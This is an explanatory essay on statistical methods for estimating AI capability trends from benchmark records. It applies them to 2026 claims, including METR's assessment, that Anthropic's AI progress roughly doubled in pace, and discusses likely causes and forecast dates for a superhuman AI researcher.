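Censoring can be useful even when the scores are known, because least squares is sensitive to how far a model fell below the record. If B had scored 139 instead of 149, the least-squares slope would have jumped to 12.4, while the censored slope would have stayed at 7.4. Least squares is more precise, however, if all five releases follow one trend. Censoring also works when a developer releases a model without publishing a score, as long as it is safe to assume that the model did not beat the record.

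The fitted line describes a typical attempt, so the records lie mostly above it. Its slope matches the frontier's only if the number of attempts and their spread stay about the same. *Parametric likelihood inference for record breaking problems* extends the method to attempts that depend on each other and to sudden shifts in the average. The shape of the distribution of deviations from the line also matters. According to *Spatio-temporal modeling for record-breaking temperature events in Spain* (2024), many studies of temperature records have found that a simple trend with normal errors does not fully explain the records.

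The marathon shows both the usefulness and weakness of the approach. Significance fitted Smith's model to the best men's time of each year from 1988 to 2014, 27 results including 10 world records. It forecast that the yearly best, as the model defines it, would pass two hours between 2030 and 2037, with the world record perhaps a few years earlier. Mabe and Smith (2026), in *How Low Can The Women's Marathon Record Go?*, list a time of 1:59:30 by Sebastian Sawe in London. They also strongly suspect that the trend in elite women's times changed in the mid-2010s, around when a new kind of running shoe arrived. Adding more results that set no record does not protect a straight-line forecast from such a change.

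### A line near the top

Quantile regression needs no rule for what counts as a record. It fits a line that a chosen share of the models, τ, should fall below. With τ = 0.9, the line minimises the sum of these penalties:

- 0.9 × the distance, for a model above the line
- 0.1 × the distance, for a model below it

The fit weights errors for models above the line nine times as heavily as errors for models below it, so about a tenth of the models end up above the line.

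Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used a smoothed version with τ = 0.98 to estimate the scores attainable with a given amount of training compute. They avoided fitting the maximum itself because outliers were common. They had thousands of models, but in a table of 230, only about five would be above a 0.98 line, which is hardly better than using the records.

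The method gives 12.5 points a year when applied to all 117 reasoning models in the September table with τ = 0.9, compared with 14.2 for the records. Its line starts about a point above the line through the records and ends two points below it in June 2026. One likely reason is that the mix of models changed. Only seven models up to February 2025 count as reasoning models, and most of them are strong, whereas Epoch AI's classification includes every later release, however small.

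The main weakness of fitting a trend to the cutoff for the top tenth of models is that the cutoff depends on how many weak models companies release. Suppose companies release 50 models a year and 10 of them are contenders for the record. The top tenth is then the better half of the contenders. If they also release 50 small models a year, the top tenth includes all ten contenders, and the line drops to the level of the weakest contender. The frontier has not changed, but the fitted trend is too flat while the small models are arriving.

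### One trend per developer

A more natural use of the models that set no record is to track each company's own best score. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) did this for eight developers on 24 benchmarks. The median time between a developer's advances on a benchmark was roughly 2.6 to 4.8 months, and was shortest for OpenAI and Anthropic. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes fitting a trend to each company's ECI scores to judge whether a new model has broken it.

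Counting each of six developers' own records in the September table gives 44 reasoning models instead of 13. The table below shows least-squares slopes in points a year, with the number of models in brackets.

| Developer | Non-reasoning models | Reasoning models | Reasoning, after partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 4.4 (6) | 14.1 (10) | 13.9 |
| Anthropic | 11.1 (5) | 15.5 (9) | 14.5 |
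| Google DeepMind | 13.8 (6) | 12.4 (6) | 12.5 |
| Alibaba | 15.7 (4) | 11.8 (6) | 12.1 |
| xAI | too few | 11.7 (6) | 12.0 |
| DeepSeek | 31.9 (3) | 9.7 (7) | 10.1 |

The last column comes from a hierarchical model, which assumes that the developers' true slopes are spread around a common average:

score = aⱼ + bⱼt + deviation, with bⱼ drawn from a normal distribution with mean B and standard deviation ω

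Each developer's estimate then moves towards the average, and the less certain ones move further:

pooled slope = w × own slope + (1 − w) × B, where w = ω² / (ω² + SE²)

For the reasoning models, B is 12.5 and ω is about 2.1. OpenAI's slope has a standard error of 0.8, so w is 0.88 and the estimate hardly changes. Google DeepMind's slope has a standard error of 2.2, so w is less than half.

The non-reasoning column is more surprising. The frontier's growth rate more than doubled with reasoning models if GPT-4 is included, but most of that change comes from OpenAI. Anthropic's pace rose by about 40%, while Google DeepMind's and Alibaba's fell. Progress didn't stop during the quiet year after GPT-4, because other companies were catching up. That doesn't disprove an acceleration at the frontier, because catching up with a known achievement is probably easier than going beyond it. The followers'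 early slopes are therefore a poor guide to how fast the leader could have moved.

Giving each developer its own starting level also makes sense because developers emphasise different skills. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) found that correlations between abilities were above 0.87 within developers but only 0.72 across all of them. A developer's emphasis can change, however. Over four releases, DeepSeek's models went from unusually strong at reasoning to relatively stronger at coding, and a shift like that could look like faster general progress on a coding benchmark. *AI Cartography* (2026) uses a related model, with separate levels and slopes for different contributors, to study how scores rise with model size.

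### A frontier that nobody observes directly

State-space models treat the frontier as a hidden quantity that changes over time. *State Space Models* gives the example of tracking a spacecraft in the Apollo programme, where unpredictable forces changed its course and instruments gave only noisy measurements at irregular intervals. For AI, the model could be:

new frontier = old frontier + growth rate × elapsed time + random change

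new growth rate = old growth rate + random change

observed score = frontier − shortfall + measurement error

The shortfall is zero or positive, so a weak model does not drag the frontier down. In the simplest version, which uses only models at the frontier, an algorithm called the Kalman filter updates the estimate after each release:

1. Predict the frontier at the release date, with a variance P for the uncertainty.
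2. Calculate the gain, P / (P + s²), where s is the measurement error.
3. Move the prediction towards the new score by that fraction of the difference.
4. Reduce the variance to (1 − gain) × P and continue to the next release.

If the prediction is 160 with a standard deviation of 2, and a new model scores 163 with an error of 1.7, the gain is 4 / (4 + 2.9), or 0.58, and the new estimate is 161.7. The filter removes some of the effect of luck from a record score.

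The key assumption is how much the growth rate can change between releases. If it can't change at all and the frontier has no random changes, the fitted trend is a straight line. If it can change a lot, the fit shows an acceleration after every big release. A dozen records can't determine this amount well, for the same reason they can't determine curvature. Including weaker models helps only if the analyst knows roughly how large their shortfalls are, because any low score can be explained if the shortfall can be any size.

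### Sixty thousand ratings of 41 models

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, estimated progress directly from results on individual tasks. They collected 60,845 ratings of answers to text-based work tasks from people with experience in the relevant jobs. The 41 models came out between June 2023 and August 2025. An answer counted as a success if the rater thought a manager would accept it without edits. The statistical model was

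log-odds of success = α + δ × release date + β × log₁₀(task length)

where δ is the growth rate and log-odds is the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.

| Models included | Ratings | Growth in log-odds a year | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | 31,596 | 0.411 | 0.020 |
| All 41 models | 60,845 | 0.382 | 0.013 |

Including all the models reduces the standard error by about a third and the estimated growth rate by 7%. For a task with a 60% success rate, the implied success rate a year later is 69.3% with the frontier estimate and 68.7% with the estimate from all models.

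That is reassuring, but the two estimates were unlikely to differ much. Mertens and colleagues defined the frontier broadly enough to cover 20 of the 41 models, including GPT-4o mini, so the same ratings make up about half of the larger sample. A comparison with strict records could have shown a bigger gap.

Mertens and colleagues cluster the standard errors by rater, because each rater scored five models on the same task and a strict rater lowers all five results. But this doesn't account for the scatter of models around the trend, so for a forecast the effective sample size is closer to 41 than to 60,000.

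### When more data make the answer worse

An estimate can be precise and wrong. The usual way to weigh the two kinds of error is

average squared error = bias² + standard error²

For the reasoning records, scatter alone gives the slope a standard error of 0.63 points a year. Even if adding other models removed this error completely, a bias of more than 0.63 points a year from the extra models would make the new estimate worse. The quantile line and the average developer both give a slope 1.7 points a year below that of the records. These slopes are reasonable measures of other things, but poor substitutes for the frontier's growth rate.

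Small and specialised models cause some of the worst distortions. DeepSeek's non-reasoning slope of 31.9 is meaningless because the series starts with a coding model that scored 95.6 on a general index. Google DeepMind's reasoning series starts and ends with cheaper Flash models. Leaving out the first lowers the slope from 12.4 to 9.7, and leaving out both gives 12.2.

Whether small models keep up with the leading ones also depends on the test. Zhang and colleagues estimated the 0.98 quantile for models with 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Between the earliest and latest dates in their data, that quantile rose from 3% to 94% on hard mathematics problems, but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, a test that relies more on knowledge.

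A regression can adjust for model size if the sizes are known. In the data from Mertens and colleagues, 14 of the 25 models from 2025 are large, compared with 6 of the 16 older ones. On a task of median length, the newer models have an advantage of 0.37 in log-odds. Adjusting for size reduces this to 0.31, so about a sixth of the apparent progress came from the larger share of large models. But developers don't publish the sizes of many leading models.

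### Many models, the same tests

Extra models also add less information than the same number of independent models would. ECI scores are fitted jointly, so they all share some error, and the scores of related models share more. Many of the models that Zhang and colleagues studied are modified versions of the same base model and probably succeed and fail on many of the same questions.

The three versions of GPT-4o in the September table scored 128.8, 129.1 and 129.4. Their intervals imply errors of about two points each. If those errors were independent, three equally good models would have only about a 2% chance of scoring so close together. More likely, the versions share most of their error, so their agreement does not show that 129 is accurate.

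If a fraction ρ of the error variance is common to n models, their average is only as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent models. With ρ = 0.5, ten models are worth 1.8 independent ones, and a hundred are worth less than two. Models from the same period also tend to take the same benchmarks, so their shared errors can tilt the trend. Testing the existing models on new benchmarks reduces these errors, while adding more models with scores on the old ones mostly does not.

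## Judging claims that AI progress is accelerating

The most influential claim about acceleration in 2026 came on 5 November, when METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its Claude models about twice as fast as before. Within days, some forecasters moved their predicted dates earlier. Part of the evidence is a fitted trend with a break in it, and the rest comes from inside Anthropic and is mostly secret.

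These questions are useful for judging this claim and others like it:

- **Points.** How many models came after the supposed change, and how much does the result depend on any one of them?
- **Selection.** Did the same rule pick the models before and after the change?
- **Interval.** Which kinds of uncertainty does the stated range cover?
- **Scale.** Would the bend survive on another reasonable scale?
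- **Search.** Did anyone look at the data before choosing the date and shape of the change?
- **Independence.** Do the supporting measures share models, tasks or assumptions?
- **Cause.** What else changed at about the same time?

### Anthropic's own slopes

Anthropic tracks its models on its own version of ECI, called AECI, which combines public benchmarks with internal ones. AECI scores are not comparable with Epoch AI's, but the ratio of two AECI slopes still shows how much the pace has changed.

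The company published such ratios in April 2026, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. (A system card is the document in which a developer reports its tests of a new model.) Earlier Claude models were close to a straight line, and Mythos Preview was well above it. Anthropic calculated the change of pace with the break at two different releases:

| Break at | Slope before, points a year | Slope after | Ratio |
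|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

Moving the break by one release more than doubles the ratio. Claude Opus 4.6 came out only 61 days before Mythos Preview, so the slope of 67.4 depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview's score. If that score were one point higher, a line between the two models would be steeper by 6 points a year. In April, the data showed one unusually good model, and nobody could tell whether the pace had changed.

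Anthropic attributed the steeper slope to human research advances made without meaningful help from the AI models of the time, according to a passage that forum user andsoitis reposted and that appears to come from the system card.

### What METR measured

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with effort equal to about two and a half full-time people. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the work. METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. It also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one, according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR did not have unrestricted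 access to the unreleased models themselves.

METR compared the pace since October 2025 with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025. On AECI it had risen 1.9-fold. Three different ranges go with this result, and they are easy to confuse:

| Range | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 1.5 to 2.8 | the 95% confidence interval for the AECI ratio |
| 1.1 to 2.9 | estimates from alternative ways of analysing the data |
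| about 1.3 to 3 | values that would not surprise METR, given all its evidence |

The confidence interval clearly excludes 1, and even the least favourable analysis gives a small speed-up. But the range of alternative analyses extends below the confidence interval, so the choice of method adds uncertainty that the interval doesn't include. The last range is a judgement rather than a calculated result.

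When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggests that 1.9 may exaggerate the change because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low. Alternatively, it suggests, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which could make 1.9 the better guide to its progress.

The estimate is also narrower than some headlines suggested, because METR's conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, where it is clear what counts as success. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), for example, described Anthropic as developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR considers the link between performance on well-specified tasks and broader ability uncertain. It also warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, which makes the newest models' scores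 less certain.

### The evidence that readers can't see

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. The removed material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can examine the AECI trend, but they can't check most of the other evidence.

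There are reasons to give METR's judgement some weight. It took no payment from Anthropic, although it accepted free tokens (the units in which AI use is billed) for the work. It also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and it had a colleague without that conflict review the member's work. But Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. METR also reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the secret evidence had several plausible interpretations, so it was not decisive even to those who saw it.

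### A jump, a faster pace, or both

The chart in METR's report includes internal models under labels such as "Model 3". dprkay (2026) used Claude to redraw the chart with other trend lines in *dprkay's Shortform*. The post mentions about ten models from after October 2025, but some appear to be earlier and later versions of the same model, so there are fewer than ten independent points.

Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue that Mythos Preview was a single step up and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. The scores of internal models count against this, and they raise the estimated ratio from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier system card, to 1.9.

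Including unreleased models can also distort the slope if they are dated differently from the others. Suppose the older models are dated by their public release and the newest by when Anthropic first had them, two months before release. If the true pace is 26 points a year, the newest scores will be about 4 points too high for their dates, which could raise a slope fitted over one year to as much as 30. A mismatch of this size would explain the step from 1.7 to 1.9, but most of the acceleration would remain. Using the same kind of date for every model avoids the problem.

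dprkay found that a jump at Mythos Preview fits the redrawn data quite well if the slope also changes, to 1.63 times its earlier value. Starting the faster slope ten weeks later gives 1.69. A line through recent models in the smaller Opus class, without any Mythos models, rises by 34.8 points a year, faster than the line for Mythos models. dprkay suggests that the Opus models may be catching up by learning from Mythos models' outputs. These figures are rough, and the post acknowledges that the error bars are large enough for the whole pattern to be noise.

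The choice affects the forecast for the next year. With an earlier slope of 15.5 points a year, a ratio of 1.63 implies a gain of about 25 points, and a ratio of 1.9 implies about 29. If there was only a jump, the forecast gain is 15.5 points.

### The best case for acceleration

The results since April are the best answer to the worry about searching for a break. By April, Anthropic had examined its data and calculated a slope of 28.8 points a year from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards, a period of less than five months. By the time METR finished, the new trend covered about a year, and dprkay reads its slope as about 29. If Mythos Preview had been a lucky score or a one-off jump, the slope should have fallen as more models came out.

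This test is imperfect because both fits include Mythos Preview and Anthropic may have revised AECI between them. The ratio also varied, as the estimate of 1.7 in the earlier system card shows. Still, the faster trend held up when later models could have contradicted it.

Public scores also suggest that progress is accelerating. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 on ECI in June 2026, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 five months later, a rate of 27 points a year, or about 25 if the revised index scores models one point higher. Both rates are well above the 14 points a year for the reasoning records up to June. A rate based on two record scores is a weak estimate, but Anthropic does not control the index.

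According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected the substantial acceleration it found, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The team's low expectations make it less likely that its choice of method led it to the result.

Together, these findings are good evidence that Anthropic's scores on well-specified tasks have risen faster since late 2025. They are weaker evidence that the pace doubled, and weaker still that the whole field sped up as much as Anthropic did. The all-developer ratio of 1.4 is a better starting point for claims about AI progress in general.

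### A threshold at exactly two

The difference between 1.9 and 2 now matters in practice because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the company's precautions to its models' capabilities, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives the threshold's two conditions. Progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and the change must plausibly be due to AI.

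In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document was less definite. It gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also called a true factor above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration factor of 1.97.

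No available measurement is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. If METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is interpreted probabilistically, the AECI ratio has roughly a 40% chance of exceeding 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks the threshold for dramatic acceleration has been crossed.

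A workable rule would name the index, the baseline period and the probability at which the company must act. A rule that required action when the chance of a doubling exceeded 25% would have given a clear answer here, while people could argue for years over whether to act under a rule that required it once progress had doubled.

### METR's wider set of tests

METR published a second report on 20 November, this time on public models. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months. They also introduced METR's own index, MCI, and added robustness checks and an appendix on how METR estimates task difficulty.

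A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which is between METR's January estimates of 131 days for the period since 2023 and 89 days for the period since 2024. It is also within the uncertainty interval for the 131-day estimate. The new figure confirms that progress is fast, but to show that progress sped up during 2026, an analyst would have to compare two periods using the same version of the tests.

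Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update shows some capabilities still growing exponentially. Exponential growth is steady progress on a log scale.

The update also added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one open-ended task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. These results matter because AI research depends on judgement as well as coding. But a score of zero doesn't show how fast models are improving, since they could improve for some time before producing their first useful design.

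Companies' records of real work pose a harder challenge. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with time horizons estimated from ECI scores. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. A constant gap would not affect the growth rate. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. Four months is short, and staff may give better models harder work. Even so, faster progress on benchmarks may not mean equally fast progress in useful work.

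### Do ECI and time horizons confirm each other?

People often support one trend by pointing to another. The post *METR Time Horizons* does this when it uses ECI to check METR's data. Both series show the faster pace from 2024, so they appear to be independent evidence of it.

The two are partly independent, since different organisations run the tests and measure difficulty differently. If one contained a simple mistake, the other would probably not show the same bend.

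The two series test many of the same models, so if a company happens to release two unusually good models in a row, both trends rise. Their tasks also overlap, since both lean towards programming and other work with checkable answers. Epoch AI cautions that the speed-up may be concentrated in this kind of work. Agreement between the series is therefore better evidence that models improved at checkable tasks than that they improved at everything.

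A simple calculation shows how much the overlap matters. Suppose each series gives a one-sided p-value of 0.04, and an analyst averages the two results. The combined p-value depends on the correlation between their errors:

| Correlation between errors | Combined p-value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.007 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.04 |

If the errors in two series have a correlation of 0.9, the second series adds almost no information. Nobody has published the correlation between the errors in ECI's and METR's trends, but it is unlikely to be near zero because both trends include some of the same models.

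AECI is more closely related to ECI than METR's horizons are, because it uses the same method and some public benchmarks. Horizons calculated from ECI scores, such as those Naam criticises, are not a second source of evidence, because any error in ECI carries over to them.

Evidence from outside benchmarks, such as data on how much research a company completes, would help more, but it has serious problems of its own. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) argues that under standard economic assumptions, this means coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output, though others at METR disagree. In one simple model, research output is proportional to the amount of code raised to the power of coding's share in research. If that share is one third, eight times as much code doubles research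 output (8^(1/3) = 2). If half of the new code is padding, the useful amount is four times as large and research output rises by a factor of about 1.6.

Staff surveys are not much better evidence of acceleration. METR (2026), in its review of Anthropic's February risk report, gave little weight to a survey of model use because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. After the release of Mythos Preview, surveyed Anthropic employees put their productivity gain at about fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates, with low confidence, that AI sped up their labour by a factor of 1.55.

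### What caused the faster pace?

Evidence that progress sped up does not establish why it did. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration, and calls this judgement substantially uncertain. It also thinks other factors probably influenced the original speed-up in late 2025. The public can't check either conclusion, because Anthropic redacted the main reasons for them.

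In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger suggests that Anthropic's speed-up may be the same effect of large-scale reasoning training that OpenAI saw a year earlier. On ordinary ECI, OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did not roughly double until late 2025. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speed-up to AI doing research, since the agents of 2024 were too weak.

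This explanation is simple and has a precedent, but it must also account for why Anthropic's trend did not change until months after the company released its first reasoning model in February 2025. Anthropic may have begun with small amounts of reasoning training and moved to large-scale training later.

It also points out that the frontier can speed up without any company speeding up. Suppose one company leads by 5 points and improves by 14 points a year, while a second improves by 20. The second takes the lead after ten months, and the frontier's growth rate rises from 14 to 20 points a year. Company revenues show the same effect. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini business, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI's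 revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. Much of the total's acceleration came from Anthropic's growing share.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. But companies also use compute to run experiments, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this accounts for much of the effect. Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt:

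software progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Suppose software progress is 2.5 times as fast as before. If research compute is no higher than it would otherwise have been, AI must have multiplied effective labour by 2.5^(1/0.55), or 5.3. If Anthropic increased research compute in proportion to labour, AI only needs to have multiplied effective labour by 2.5, and labour accounts for 55% of the speed-up on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying that 55% by METR's 80% gives 44% for AI's labour, in line with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half.

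Part of this dispute is about what "due to AI" means. Anthropic may have bought the extra compute because AI researchers could make use of it. The compute and the AI would each have been less useful without the other. The distinction matters for policy because a government can limit research compute more easily than it can limit the help researchers get from AI.

Cotra works in the opposite direction and asks how much AI must help researchers if it has doubled the overall pace. Let m be the rate of improvement in algorithms and c the growth in training compute, both on a log scale:

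overall pace = m + c

If the contribution from training compute, c, stays the same, doubling the overall pace requires the contribution from algorithms, m, to rise to 2m + c, an increase by a factor of 2 + c/m. That factor is 2.5 if training compute contributes half as much as algorithms, and 3 if it contributes equally. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3. If labour and research compute matter equally for improving algorithms, labour has to increase by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. New ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra puts the current requirement at perhaps ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times from internal models.

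The agreement between ten and twelve is less reassuring than it looks, because the spring survey answers were 2.6 times as high as Redwood Research's estimate. Dividing twelve by 2.6 gives 4.6, which is still within the range of 4 to 9 but less than half of what Cotra thinks Anthropic now needs.

The same arithmetic suggests that AI did not start the faster trend. A labour gain of 1.55 multiplies the pace of software progress by 1.55^0.55, or about 1.27. Under Cotra's assumptions about training compute, the overall pace then rises by only 14 to 18%, a small part of a 90% acceleration. The 1.55 figure is also an estimate for spring 2026, months after the trend changed.

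This complicates METR's attribution. If other factors produced most of the extra speed in late 2025 but produce only a fifth of it now, their effect must have faded as AI's grew, and by about the same amount. That could have happened, since the boost from a one-off improvement in training is temporary. Or the pace may have risen during the year, and the straight line doesn't show the change. dprkay favours this second explanation and guesses that the pace was about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached twice the old rate only recently. The error bars are too wide to show which explanation is right.

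Future records should provide better evidence of what caused the faster pace. If the cause is reasoning training, progress should slow once that training takes up most of the training budget and can't keep expanding. *METR Time Horizons* predicts this slowdown in 2026 or 2027. If the cause is AI's help with research, the pace should hold or keep rising as the models improve. A constant pace would be harder to interpret because, as Cotra explains, new ideas get harder to find, so AI has to help more and more just to maintain the same pace.

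Benchmark records alone can't settle whether AI progress is accelerating. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development. A direct test would compare similar research projects with and without AI assistance, or give some teams the newest internal model later than others. Neither test would require Anthropic to reveal its methods.

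### From a ratio to a forecast

The AI Futures Project based a large change in its forecasts on METR's estimate. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts when a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will arrive, meaning roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Even the team member who expected it soonest had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Everyone on the team now thinks it will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

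They first convert METR's result into the part due to AI, which they put at 1.7. The arithmetic is easy to reproduce. A ratio of 1.9 is an increase of 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72. They then use several methods:

| Method | Forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Their full model, restricted to runs with a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Recent pace extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
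| Rising AI speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's graph of how far it has automated research tasks | late 2027 |
| Staff reports of AI's help, extended exponentially | mid-2028 |

The straight-line method gives a rough idea of how the forecast depends on METR's range. From September 2026 to the following July or September is 10 to 12 months. At 1.9 times the old pace, this equals 19 to 23 months of progress at the old rate. The dates for other ratios follow by dividing that amount by the new pace:

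| Pace compared with before | Part due to AI, if its share is 80% | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.2 times | around the end of 2027 or early 2028 |
| 1.9 times | 1.7 times | July to September 2027 |
| 3 times | 2.6 times | spring 2027 |

Using the low end of METR's range moves this forecast back by about five months, which puts "probably in 2027" in doubt. It would also remove most of the surprise, since an AI-driven speed-up of 1.2 is within the range Greenblatt had predicted. A lower ratio probably has a larger effect than the table shows, because the straight-line method ignores AI further speeding up its own development. In the full model, a weaker effect today also means slower acceleration later.

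The full model's date of February 2027 needs particular caution, because keeping only the runs that match a speed-up of 1.7 treats an uncertain estimate as a fact. Before METR's report, even the most aggressive version of the model gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November 2026. Suppose METR's evidence is ten times as likely if the true speed-up is at least 1.7 as it is if the speed-up is smaller. The probability then rises from 4% to 29%, and reaching 50% would require a ratio of 24 instead of ten. This calculation relies too heavily on the old model, because a surprise of this size is also evidence that the model was wrong. Lifland and colleagues conclude that it was wrong and consider several possible reasons, without settling on one.

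Adding a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 as a second condition made the full model's forecast later. A path from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is less steep than the model's typical route to 1.7.

The methods are not fully independent, because some of them share inputs. The full model and the straight line both use METR's estimate of the recent pace. The method based on staff reports and one version of the method based on ECI points both use the same chart of self-reported gains. If METR's estimate or the staff reports are too high, several of the dates will be too early at once.
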